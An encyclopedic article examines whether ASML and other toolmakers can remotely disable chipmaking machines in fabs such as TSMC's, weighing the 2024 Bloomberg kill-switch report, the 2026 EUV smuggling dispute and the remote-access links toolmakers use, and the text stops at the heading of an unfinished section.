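# Remote disabling of installed chipmaking machines

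## Why chipmaking machines depend on their makers after installation

Remotely disabling a chipmaking machine means stopping it, or keeping it from restarting, from outside the factory. The machine's maker is best placed to do this, because a chipmaker that buys a machine outright still needs the maker's parts, software and engineers to keep it running well. The idea became widely known in May 2024, when Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML could shut down its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded the island. Newspapers call this a kill switch, though the term suggests a purpose-built button rather than this continuing dependence.

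### What a fab does

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. It builds the chips in layers, repeating similar steps for each one. Machines deposit a film of material on the wafer and coat it with a light-sensitive resist, and another machine prints a pattern into the resist with light. After the fab bakes and develops the resist, reactive gases etch away the unwanted material. The fab may also bombard the wafer with ions to tune its electrical properties before it strips off the remaining resist. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, turning a bare wafer into finished chips involves hundreds of steps and can take six months.

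The printing step is lithography, and the machine that does it is a scanner. A scanner sends light through or off a mask, which carries the master pattern, then shrinks the image and focuses it on a small area of the wafer. It shifts the wafer and prints again. The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature it can print:

$$\mathrm{CD} = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{\mathrm{NA}}$$

Here CD is the feature size, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how well the optics gather and focus that light. The factor k₁ covers improvements elsewhere in the optics and the process. To print finer patterns, a toolmaker (a company that builds machines for fabs) can shorten the wavelength or increase the NA, and toolmakers have done both for forty years.

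### EUV and immersion DUV

Two kinds of scanner matter most here. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that wavelength. No lamp or laser produces this light directly. ASML's *Our business strategy* explains that the machine fires laser pulses at tiny droplets of tin in a near vacuum, 60,000 times a second in the latest commercial version, and that each droplet explodes into a plasma that gives off the light. Almost every material absorbs EUV, so mirrors have to direct it to the wafer.

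Leading fabs still use DUV machines to print most layers of a microchip, and use EUV machines for the most intricate ones. An immersion DUV scanner can partly replace EUV by printing a single layer in several passes, which is how the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has made chips of the "7-nanometre" generation. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as inefficient, hard to scale and prone to defects, and identifies no current alternative to EUV for chips at five nanometres and below.

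The price gap between types of scanner is large. The average prices below are ASML's (2025) revenue from each type divided by the number sold. They include some second-hand machines, which probably lowers the averages for the cheaper types slightly.

| Kind of scanner | Wavelength | Units ASML sold in 2025 | Average revenue per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV, newest "High NA" type | 13.5 nm | 4 | €289 million |
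| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 44 | €237 million |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm, through water | 131 | €79 million |
| Dry DUV (argon fluoride) | 193 nm | 16 | €27 million |
| Dry DUV (krypton fluoride) | 248 nm | 78 | €13 million |
| i-line | 365 nm | 54 | €6 million |

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. In DUV, it competes with two Japanese firms, Nikon and Canon, of which only Nikon sells immersion scanners.

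### Who buys the machines, and who makes the others

Very few companies can afford a fab full of these machines. ASML's two largest customers brought in 38% of its 2025 sales, and the largest alone paid it €7.8 billion. ASML does not name that customer, but it is probably TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), which makes chips to other firms' designs. Customers in Taiwan accounted for a quarter of ASML's sales, and TSMC has bought more EUV machines than any other company. Intel is also a customer. The major memory-chip customers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Chinese customers cannot buy EUV machines but still accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2025.

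Lithography is one of many steps in chipmaking, and companies other than ASML dominate the rest. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make most of the machines for deposition and etching. KLA, also American, leads in inspection machines, which measure printed patterns and check for defects. All four companies service what they sell, so in principle the question of remote disablement applies to their machines too. A fab can no more make chips without its etchers than without its scanners. ASML gets the attention because it is the only company that makes EUV machines.

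### What ASML may sell to China

As of late 2026, no EUV machine may go to China, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one there, according to XM's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, a Reuters story from September 2024. For immersion DUV machines, the rules depend on the model. The Netherlands has required a licence for the NXT:2000i and its successors since September 2023, and ASML warned Chinese customers not to expect those machines from 2024 onward. Two older models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, have needed a Dutch licence since 7 September 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024); ASML previously applied to Washington for those licences. These are the immersion scanners a Chinese fab can still hope to buy, unless it is one of the limited number of advanced fabs that American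 rules single out. Dry DUV machines remain on general sale, apart from American limits on dealing with certain Chinese companies. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would extend the restrictions to immersion DUV machines generally and to support for machines already delivered, and would give allies 150 days to comply, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The Dutch trade minister told parliament on 26 November that the government opposes the bill's reach beyond American borders, according to Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026). In June 2026, American officials told ASML they suspected an EUV machine had reached China despite the ban. ASML denied it, and by late July nobody had published evidence that one had.

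### What a machine needs after delivery

ASML tests most machines in its own cleanroom, ships them, installs them in the customer's fab and tests them again there. From then on the customer owns the machine. The standard warranty covers labour and non-consumable parts for twelve months, after which the customer pays for upkeep. Service and upgrades brought ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its total sales, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. The direct costs of that business were about €4 billion. ASML therefore has strong commercial reasons to stay involved with its installed base, the machines in customers' fabs, regardless of what governments want.

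Much of the work on an installed EUV machine is keeping thousands of interdependent processes within margins that Gilli and colleagues describe as often smaller than an atom. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can have huge implications. The machine therefore needs continuous calibration. Measuring machines check the patterns on printed wafers, and software calculates corrections for the exposures that follow. ASML says its scanners could not print the features of advanced chips without this control software. So a neglected scanner may keep running while a growing share of the chips it prints are useless, which is nearly as bad for a fab as the scanner stopping.

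Chipmaking machines also need a supply of parts. One example is the pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps contamination off the mask. Strictly, it belongs to the mask, but the light that prints each wafer has to pass through it. Because almost everything absorbs EUV light, the membrane has to be extremely thin, and it is damaged by the light it lets through. 3DTested's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* describes pellicle durability and defects as a long-standing bottleneck. A fab that uses pellicles needs a steady supply of new ones.

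TSMC now makes its own, though, so it no longer depends on an outside supplier for this part. The German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, however, is the sole supplier of ASML's lenses, mirrors and collectors (the collector gathers light from the exploding tin), under an exclusive arrangement, so a chipmaker that needs a new EUV mirror has no other source. ASML says it would effectively have no business left if Zeiss stopped delivering for a prolonged period.

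Software also ties the customer to the maker, though more loosely. ASML sells upgrades for installed machines. One recent package brought EUV scanners already in customers' fabs up to the standard of its latest model, which prints 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than its predecessor. ASML licenses some software for a fixed period and, when deciding when to book the revenue, treats its own support as integral to the customer's ability to keep using that software. This accounting judgement does not establish whether anything on the machine stops when a licence lapses. For some light sources, ASML bills for maintenance each month based on the number of pulses fired.

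The last reason is diagnosis. A scanner has more than 100,000 sensors and actuators, which produce an enormous amount of data. When a machine fails, someone has to use that data to quickly work out which of many possible faults is responsible, because, according to ASML's *Customer support*, an idle scanner can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. AI tools now help predict failures and narrow down causes, but ASML says EUV still relies heavily on experienced people.

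### How maker and customer divide the work

ASML employs around 10,000 people in customer support. First-line engineers work on the machine inside the fab, supported by a second line of specialists in particular modules, such as the stages that position the wafer and the mask. ASML profiles one of these specialists, Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines from Chandler, Arizona. Alameda starts the day with the night shift's report on the past twelve hours, then reads data traces remotely while first-line colleagues stand at the machine. Alameda also plans the scheduled maintenance and asks the customer for more time on the machine only when the data justify it. If the local team can't solve a problem, Alameda asks ASML's regional network for help.

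Alameda says about 95% of problems never get that far. This is one engineer's figure from a company web page, and the share may well be lower at a newer site. Still, on an ordinary day the machines depend mostly on people who live near the fab, and less on headquarters in the Netherlands than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. ASML also keeps spare parts near its customers' machines and fills more than 99% of requests within 24 hours. If the link to the Netherlands were cut, those engineers and parts would still be there, at least for a while.

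How much servicing a customer does itself depends on its contract. ASML offers full-service agreements, agreements for a limited amount of labour, and agreements that only guarantee parts, and customers can also order repairs one at a time. ASML lists as a business risk that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire third parties. Even so, when it opened an EUV training centre in Tainan, Taiwan, in 2020, it expected to train 360 EUV engineers a year there, some for its own staff and some for its customers.

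The closest form of cooperation is the joint service contract. According to a May 2024 Bloomberg report, republished in full by TechCentral, certain customers with these contracts, including TSMC, do some of the routine maintenance themselves and have access to their own machines' system to do so. EUV machines stand in cleanrooms, where every visitor has to wear a special suit, so a company with dozens of scanners will want its own staff on hand. TSMC has also built its own models to predict when a scanner will need attention, which has cut unplanned stoppages.

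Older, simpler machines seem to depend less on their makers, but still to need some support. About 95% of the systems ASML sold in the past thirty years are still in use, many with second or third owners. Nearly all of its PAS 5500 scanners, a line from the early 1990s, are still running. But ASML has had to redesign some of the scanners' electronics, because suppliers stopped making the originals and the engineers who understood them were retiring.

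Chipmakers' dependence on the manufacturer has hardly begun to fade with EUV machines. Gilli and colleagues argue that owning a machine does not give a chipmaker the ability to keep it performing competitively, since so much of the knowledge lies in accumulated experience and relationships with suppliers. TSMC has more of that experience than any other customer, but it still does not make the optics. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. They did not say how quickly, which matters because a fab that can run for a year on its stored parts is much less vulnerable to a supply cutoff than one that can run for two weeks.

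## What ASML and TSMC are reported to be able to do

Almost everything the public knows about ASML and TSMC's reported ability to disable chipmaking machines remotely comes from one news story. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* appeared on 21 May 2024, the day after Taiwan inaugurated President Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing had called an "instigator of war". The story's seven reporters relied entirely on anonymous sources for their account of the capability.

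### Bloomberg's claims and the people behind them

Bloomberg appears to have cited at least four people, two who spoke about American worries and "two others" who spoke about ASML's dealings with the Dutch government. It attributed several claims, including how the shut-off works, only to "the people", which could mean all of them or only some. The table is based on the full text that TechCentral reprinted.

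| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| ASML and TSMC have ways to disable the most advanced machines if China invades | "People familiar with the matter", no number given |
| American officials privately raised the danger of an attack with Dutch and Taiwanese officials | Two people |
| ASML reassured officials that it could disable the machines remotely, when the Dutch government met the company about the threat | Two other people |
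| The Netherlands has run simulations of an invasion | The same two others |
| The remote shut-off applies to EUV machines | No source given |
| ASML can force the shut-off remotely, as part of servicing and updates | "The people", no number given |
| EUV machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts | "The people", no number given |

The central claim is therefore two people's account of what ASML told officials. Bloomberg did not say who the two people worked for, or report that anyone had tested the shut-off or seen a machine stop. ASML had some reason to reassure the officials, because their government decides where it may sell its machines. But it would be taking a large risk if it misled its own government about what would happen in a war. ASML probably does have some ability to disable the machines remotely, though it may be narrower or slower than "kill switch" suggests.

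Bloomberg's account of TSMC's part is much vaguer. It named TSMC in the headline and the first sentence but never explained what the company would do. It attributed the remote shut-off to ASML and wrote only that TSMC had "ways" to disable machines. This is unsurprising, since TSMC's staff run the machines every day and can reach the machines' own system under the joint service contract with ASML, so they could stop a scanner without ASML's help. Bloomberg's sources did not address the less obvious question of whether TSMC could do it from outside Taiwan, or after its staff had fled.

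Bloomberg reported only on EUV machines, and not on whether ASML could also shut off the DUV scanners that print most of a chip's layers. If ASML can't, an invader who lost every EUV machine in Taiwan would be unable to make the most advanced chips but would still have many working scanners of older types.

Bloomberg wrote that an EUV machine needs regular servicing and updates, and that ASML is able, "as part of that", to shut the machine down remotely, which "would act as a kill switch". The words "act as" suggest that ASML would be using its ordinary maintenance access for an unusual purpose. "As part of that" could mean that ASML can use the maintenance link to stop a machine at any time, or that it can do so only during a service or an update. In the second case, the shut-off might have to wait for the next update, and a customer (or an occupier) might be able to refuse it. Bloomberg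 also did not say whether TSMC's engineers could restart a machine afterwards, which would determine whether the shutdown was temporary or permanent.

According to Bloomberg, ASML says it can't access its customers' proprietary data. This does not contradict the sources' account of remote disabling, because a maker could be unable to see the chip designs a fab is printing and still be able to stop the scanner.

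Spokespeople for ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment at the time. The White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not answer Bloomberg's emails.

### How the story changed as others retold it

Other outlets rewrote Bloomberg's story, mostly without sources of their own, and several changed it. The most consequential change was describing an ability as a device. Bloomberg's sources had said that ASML could disable the machines remotely, but had not mentioned a device or anyone installing one. Data Center Dynamics reported that ASML had "installed a kill switch" into an EUV machine it had sold to TSMC, apparently only one machine, and that ASML was believed to have done this during servicing. Asia Business Daily's *ASML to Remotely Halt Semiconductor Equipment if China Invades Taiwan* referred to a "remote shutdown device".

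If ASML had added a special component for disabling its machines remotely, an engineer working for the occupier could look for it and remove it. ASML would also have had to either tell TSMC, one of its largest customers, about the component or hide it from them. An ability that comes with maintenance access is harder to remove, because a customer who blocks that access also loses some of the maintenance.

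Some journalists suggested how a shutdown might work. The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) attributed to Bloomberg the idea that ASML could force the shutdown through a software update applied during maintenance. That is one reasonable reading of Bloomberg's sentence, but it is more specific than the sentence itself, and The Register acknowledged that it wasn't clear how a remote shutdown would work. ASML's website mentions millions of lines of code that steer its lithography systems, and TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) called it "not unlikely" that one of those lines contained a kill switch, which is a guess based on the size of the software. A few paragraphs later, TNW said it was uncertain whether ASML could shut the machines down remotely at all.

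Journalists also gave conflicting accounts of who did what. Bloomberg reported that the Netherlands had run the invasion simulations, while Data Center Dynamics attributed them to ASML. A state exercise would mean that the Dutch government had been planning for a war over Taiwan, whereas a company exercise might be ordinary business-risk planning. Neither version establishes that the participants practised shutting anything down. heise online's *In case China invades Taiwan* said only that the possibility of a shutdown "probably" played a role. It also said that ASML gave its assurance to the American government, whereas Bloomberg described a meeting between ASML and the Dutch. According to NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024), ASML reassured the Dutch after American officials had raised their concerns. That order of events is plausible, but Bloomberg's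 report did not specify one.

Evertiq's *ASML* presented the capability as a plan, announcing that ASML and TSMC "will shut their factories down" if China invades. None of Bloomberg's sources had said that anyone had decided to use the shut-off, or who would give the order. Evertiq also raised a sensible doubt about whether a remote command would be needed. EUV machines need many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay in Taiwan through an invasion, and the machines would stop without them.

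Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024), published two days after the first story, also changed that story's wording. It summarised the story as reporting that ASML and TSMC could both disable the machines remotely, but the original had used "remotely" only for ASML. Bloomberg may have learned more in those two days, but the follow-up contains no new evidence about TSMC, so the change was probably made only for brevity.

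### Mark Liu's "non-operable" factory

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that nobody could control TSMC by force and that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". Bloomberg ended its story with this remark, presenting it as a hint that an invader would find the company's machines out of order. Bloomberg dated the interview to September, while the Taipei Times version of the story gives the date as "September last year", which would be 2023.

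That date looks wrong. The transcript of CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) shows Liu giving this answer in a programme that aired on 31 July 2022, and The Register also dates the interview to 2022. The two wordings differ slightly, but CNN labels its text a rush transcript, so the difference is more likely to come from transcription than from a second interview with almost the same answer. Liu was therefore speaking nearly two years before the kill-switch story, in the week when Washington and Beijing were arguing over whether Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, would visit Taiwan.

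Zakaria had asked whether TSMC's importance protected Taiwan or made it a target. In his full answer, which is clearer than the excerpt, Liu said the factory depends on real-time contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for everything "from materials to chemicals to spare parts to engineering software diagnosis". He argued that these would stop coming if someone took the factory by force.

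Liu described service denial, in which suppliers withhold parts, engineers, software and advice, and the machines degrade or stop. This requires no shut-off command, and suppliers don't need to agree on a policy if the war has closed the ports. The remark is good evidence that TSMC's chairman thought an occupied fab could not run for long, but poor evidence for a remote switch, which Liu did not mention. The closest Liu came was the reference to software diagnosis, which suggests that engineers abroad were already examining problems in TSMC's fabs over some kind of data link.

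### The 2026 dispute over a missing machine

More detail about such links emerged two years after Bloomberg's story, in an argument about smuggling. In meetings, at least one of which was held in April 2026, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, raised with ASML's senior executives the possibility that an EUV machine had reached China. Bloomberg reported this on 19 June. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri, reported that ASML told Reuters that day that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment specially designed for one.

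According to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, ASML argued that it was close to impossible for anyone to move an EUV machine, let alone run it, without the company knowing. Each machine is as big as a school bus and weighs about 180 tonnes, and ASML builds few of them and has to service them constantly.

After the April meeting, ASML also privately prepared a document for officials in Washington, titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China". Bloomberg saw a copy, and TechSpot relayed the main points. ASML counted 314 EUV machines in use around the world and 26 that had been decommissioned, none of them in China. It said it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across the fleet. It also said customers could not remove or relocate a machine without its involvement, because of the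 special handling required.

This did not satisfy senior American officials, who said anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith and that they had evidence it had sent Chinese customers specialised transport equipment and other components for use with EUV machines. ASML denied this too. The officials would not release any records, saying the information was sensitive, and did not claim to have proof that an EUV machine was running in China. People briefed on the allegation call it "unverified" yet "not unfounded" in The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, published in July.

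The public evidence that a complete ASML machine went to China is weak. Many of the industry experts The Economist consulted thought it highly unlikely. Some found it more plausible that related components had reached China, perhaps through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. That remains possible, and ASML's count of complete machines can't show whether it happened.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told The Economist on 2 July that the Netherlands was not investigating the accusation at that point. The next day, civil servants sent him draft answers to questions from a member of parliament. Their covering note, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), describes Bloomberg's article as passing on "geruchten", or rumours. In the more guarded official reply, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen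 (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament on 10 July that the authorities act when there is reason for enforcement, and that there was none at the time.

### Monitoring a machine and controlling it

ASML's document implies that the company's EUV machines are normally connected to it through a remote channel, the data link a maker uses to monitor, diagnose or update a machine in a customer's fab. Otherwise, ASML could hardly notice a loss of connectivity across the fleet. If ASML's claim is accurate, TSMC's EUV machines regularly send it telemetry, meaning operating data. That makes the 2024 kill-switch story somewhat more believable, since a shut-off command needs a route into the fab.

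This doesn't confirm that the machines can be disabled remotely, however, because a link that carries data out of a fab need not accept commands coming in. ASML is quoted as telling Washington that it can detect trouble and that customers can't move a machine without ASML, but not that it can stop one. If ASML could switch off any EUV machine in the world, it might have been expected to say so, because being able to stop a machine that turned up in China would have answered a good part of Lutnick's worry. The omission is weak evidence, though, since only parts of the document are public and ASML has an obvious reason not to advertise to chipmakers that somebody else can turn off a machine they have paid for.

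If soldiers occupied a fab in Taiwan and cut its connections to the outside world, ASML's systems would register that they had lost contact with dozens of machines at once, but ASML could no longer send those machines a shut-off command. It would have to send the command before the connections were cut, or have set up the machines beforehand to stop by themselves when they lose contact, and Bloomberg's sources described neither arrangement.

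Monitoring is far better suited to the problem Lutnick raised than to an invasion. If one machine disappears from a customer's fab in peacetime, ASML can see that it has stopped reporting, call the customer and send an engineer to look. In an invasion, everyone would know where the machines were. ASML's point about transport would also matter little, because an occupying army could try to run the machines where they stood.

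Telemetry has limits even for detecting smuggling. The 26 decommissioned machines presumably send no data, so ASML must know where they are from its records and its role in moving them. The same applies to spare parts and modules that aren't installed in a working machine. If a machine stops sending data, ASML can't tell from that alone whether the machine has a network fault or is being moved to another country. ASML also wrote the document to persuade sceptical officials, and nobody outside the company has published a check of how well its detection works.

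### What officials and companies have said since

The most direct on-the-record statement came from Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, two days after Bloomberg's first story. When a lawmaker asked him about the report, Wu replied, "According to today's smart chip manufacturing technology, it can be done," Bloomberg reported. He added that machinery in any industry can be remotely controlled, and even stopped, if it is connected online.

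Wu's answer supports a weaker claim than the headline suggested. The minister had taken office that week and was reasoning from how connected machines generally work, without claiming to know of any arrangement between ASML, TSMC and their governments. Wu also did not say who would stop the machines. The general rule is too broad, because whether an online machine can be stopped from outside depends on how its owner and maker have set up the connection. Still, the Taiwanese minister notably neither dismissed the idea nor objected to it when asked in public about a foreign company's power over the island's most valuable factories.

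When The Register asked ASML about a kill switch in 2024, the company declined to comment and confirmed only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance, like most of the machinery in a chip factory. TNW got no comment either. Since then, neither ASML nor TSMC appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the capability, or said how far it extends.

When Bloomberg reported in 2026 that an EUV machine might be in China, ASML issued a flat and detailed denial the same day. It issued no such denial in 2024 of the story that it could switch off its customers' machines, although it would have had good reason to if the story were false. This is mild evidence that the story was at least partly true, but ASML may also have seen some advantage in leaving Beijing unsure, or the governments involved may have asked it to keep quiet.

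The Dutch government's silence is even harder to interpret. In the July 2026 reply to parliament, Sjoerdsma said that the cabinet does not publicly discuss the content of its contacts with individual companies or other countries, and for that reason declined to assess ASML's denial. The questions were about the alleged machine in China, not remote shutdown, but the same rule would cover the conversation that Bloomberg's sources described in 2024. If the government follows the rule, it would refuse to discuss that conversation whether ASML had promised a working switch, a vague possibility or nothing.

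There is hardly any evidence on whether other toolmakers can disable their machines remotely. Bloomberg's story concerned ASML's EUV machines, and none of the outlets that retold it reported a similar ability at Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron or Nikon. Wu's remark would apply to their machines if they are online, but it was only a general observation about connected equipment. The gap matters because a company that could stop its machines remotely could halt a fab without ASML's help, even a fab with no EUV machines.

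## How a maker could stop a machine from a distance

Remote disablement is any act or arrangement by which a maker, from outside the fab, stops a machine or keeps it from restarting without the maker's consent. The term excludes several other things that would idle a fab in a war. It doesn't cover TSMC's own engineers switching off a scanner, because they work for the owner, or an ASML engineer removing a part in the cleanroom, because the engineer is on site. It also doesn't cover a blockade that keeps spare parts out of Taiwan, because the machines would stay idle even if ASML wanted them to run.

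A stop that the fab's staff can undo in five minutes meets the definition but is of very little use, so who can restart a machine matters at least as much as who can stop it.

### Four means of stopping a machine

The most direct method is for the maker to send a command over the remote channel. The maker can also design the machine to run only with an expiring authorisation, which the maker must keep renewing, or fit a lock triggered by an event, such as the machine being moved to another building. Service denial, in which the maker withholds support, needs no special design. It amounts to disablement only once the machine has stopped or prints nothing usable, and until then the machine just works less well.

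| Means | Live connection needed? | Speed | Reversible? | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command over the remote channel | Yes, when the maker sends it | Possibly minutes, or the next update if the command travels in one | Yes, unless it also erases or damages something | The maker, and perhaps the customer's engineers |
| Expiring authorisation | Not for the stop itself, but each renewal has to reach the machine | Up to one full term after the last renewal | Yes, with a new authorisation | The maker |
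| Lock triggered by an event | No | At the event, or at the next attempt to start | Yes, with the maker's release | The maker, usually after a check |
| Service denial | No | Gradual, and nobody has published a figure for EUV | Mostly, though recalibration could take a long time | The maker, or anyone else with the parts and the skill |

These entries are based on how each method works in principle. Details would depend on the design, and a maker could combine several methods in one machine.

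A stop command needs a connection, which an invader has most reason to cut just when the maker would send the command. Expiring authorisations and event locks avoid that problem, but the maker has to decide the conditions for a stop in advance, and the machine then stops under those conditions whether or not anyone still wants it to.

### What passes over a toolmaker's remote channel

In 1999, ASML began looking for a way to connect to its customers' machines, and it introduced one to them in 2005 or 2006, according to *Jurgen Zijlstra*, a short profile by the chip-equipment trade association SEMI of an ASML employee who worked on it. The product, secureWISE, now belongs to the American software company PDF Solutions, which said when it announced the purchase that more than 100 equipment vendors used secureWISE to "connect and control" their tools in over 190 fabs. Other vendors can therefore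 connect to their machines this way too, although press coverage of kill switches is almost entirely about ASML.

PDF Solutions' *secureWISE* describes the general arrangement. A private, subscriber-only network links toolmakers to fabs through encrypted tunnels. A server at each fab checks who is connecting, controls what they may do and logs what they did. The fab then has one entrance to guard instead of what might be dozens. PDF Solutions maintains these servers, so a third company sits between the toolmaker and the machine.

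The most detailed public account of ASML's side is *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (Gerhardt, 2025), a set of slides that a senior system engineer at ASML prepared for a conference of PDF Solutions' users. According to the slides, the link supports all of ASML's machines, which would include its DUV scanners. Lithography machines need performance monitoring around the clock, and ASML's staff download files from them as needed or on a schedule. Staff can also view a machine's screen remotely and, "upon operator approval", take control of it. Gerhardt also lists a function for sending "authorized commands to equipment".

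That function is the best public evidence that ASML has the technical means to disable a machine remotely. ASML's link evidently carries instructions into the fab as well as data out of it. But Gerhardt mentions operator approval only for screen control, and does not explain who authorises the commands or what they can make a machine do. They could be harmless, such as requests for a new log file.

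Gerhardt names performance monitoring, yield improvement and predictive maintenance among the uses of the data that leaves the fab, and says the volume of machine data has tripled in ten years. Toolmakers once received such data mainly to get new machines running and to diagnose faults. Semiconductor Engineering's *Zero-Trust Data Sharing Architectures Redefining Chip Manufacturing* says that chipmakers, materials suppliers and equipment vendors must now work together to get a good yield from all the advanced processes below ten nanometres. The most advanced fabs, which an invader would presumably want most, would therefore also lose the most by cutting the link.

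@lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous writer who describes thirty years of work in lithography, writes in *Lithography War* (2026) that scanners generate a stream of machine data that even the fabs running them can't see. If that is right, a fab can control whether the link is open but can't as easily judge everything that passes through it.

### Who approves a session

Toolmakers say that customers control remote access to the machines. Farah, a product-line director at Applied Materials, explained in 2020 that under the company's service agreements, a server in the customer's fab normally collects data from the machines, and the customer fully controls access to it. Remote connection is an optional extra. A customer who takes it agrees at the start of the contract which Applied Materials experts may connect, and is responsible for the passwords. A customer who declines it can still have an Applied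 Materials engineer look at the data on site.

Advantest, a Japanese maker of chip-testing machines, likewise lets customers set the level of access under their own security policy, according to its *Remote Support Services*, and its engineers can take remote control of the equipment. Tokyo Electron told SEMI that it analyses data from sensors on customers' machines over a remote connection. None of these companies mentions an ability to disable a machine against the customer's wishes, but that is weak evidence that they lack one, because they would be unlikely to advertise it in a brochure for a maintenance contract.

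Fabs may have less control over remote access than the brochures suggest. SEMI's *Securing Fab Data*, reporting on a presentation by the New York research centre NY CREATES, warns that fabs often have a limited view of what vendors do during remote access, and that vendors' privileges frequently exceed what the work requires. This was a general warning to the industry, not a finding about ASML or TSMC, but it makes it more plausible that a toolmaker could do something to a machine that the contract never mentioned.

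If the server at the fab works as PDF Solutions describes, whoever administers it can refuse a connection. That person works for the chipmaker in peacetime but might work for the occupier after an invasion. The occupier might also disconnect the cable.

### How updates reach a machine, and how isolated fabs are

Software can reach a machine over the remote channel. PDF Solutions says the server in the fab scans every file for viruses before passing it on, including updates sent to equipment. Engineers can also bring software in on a service laptop or a memory stick.

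Installing an update generally means taking the machine out of production. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Version 2.0 Semiconductor Manufacturing Profile* (2025), a draft from the American standards agency, notes that fabs can tolerate very little of the downtime that is standard for other computer systems, and that they often cannot patch older systems at all. A toolmaker probably can't push an update into a leading fab whenever it likes, because the fab has to schedule the downtime, and an occupier could refuse to.

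According to AMEYA360's *TSMC WannaCry infection forces shutdowns, financial losses*, a supplier accidentally shut down several TSMC plants in 2018 by installing infected software on a new tool and connecting the tool to TSMC's network. The malware, a version of the WannaCry worm, spread to more than 10,000 unpatched Windows 7 machines and made them crash and reboot endlessly. The plants, in three Taiwanese cities, were down for much of a weekend. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that patching those computers required downtime and the help of the equipment makers.

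That shutdown showed that a single supplier's software can stop several fabs at once, though TSMC had them running again within days. It was unintentional, and it happened through ordinary Windows computers rather than a scanner's control software. TSMC has since promoted SEMI E187, an industry security standard for fab equipment, and says its purchase contracts require new machines to comply. As chipmakers get better at blocking malicious instructions, it may become harder for a toolmaker to send an instruction that the chipmaker hasn't agreed to.

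Sources disagree about how isolated fabs keep their machines. Hagiwara Solutions' *Current Security Challenges in Semiconductor Manufacturing and Effective Countermeasures* says many chip production environments remain "air-gapped" (with no outside network connection) or rely on standalone systems. SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof* describes fab equipment as networked and remotely maintained. According to PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor*, the industry believed for over two decades that secure remote access was impossible. That belief can't have been universal, because ASML has used secureWISE, a remote-access platform, since 2005.

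Hagiwara and PDF Solutions each describe an industry that would need the product they are selling. Both are probably right, but about different fabs. ASML says it can detect a lost connection anywhere in its EUV fleet, which suggests that EUV machines are among the more connected ones. A maker can't assume the same of an old DUV scanner in its third owner's fab.

### Commands, and the stolen harvesters of Melitopol

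The best-known case of a remote command against an invading army involves farm machinery. Russian troops captured the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in March 2022 and took the stock of a John Deere dealership there. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that the thieves shipped the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya but could not use them because someone had locked them remotely. The dealership lost 27 machines in total, worth nearly $5 million.

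The evidence for this story, a favourite example of a kill switch, is thin. DW notes that CNN relied on an unnamed source in Melitopol. Other outlets based their accounts on CNN's but differed on the details. Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, wrote that only some of the equipment had been disabled. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, reported that only some of it had gone as far as Chechnya. The magazine also credited the dealership, Agrotek, with disabling the machines. If that is right, the seller stopped them rather than the manufacturer, so the case is not strictly one of remote disablement by a maker.

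Assuming the core of the story is true, a remote command worked because the harvesters kept their connection when they were moved. The dealer's side could follow them by GPS to a village in Chechnya, so at least some of them were still connected after the theft. That left time for someone to discover the theft, think about it and send the command days later.

A scanner's link, by contrast, runs through a server in the fab, which is what an invader would capture. ASML would also be disabling machines that its customer owns and might still be using, whereas the dealer in Melitopol locked machines stolen from its own stock.

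### Permissions that expire

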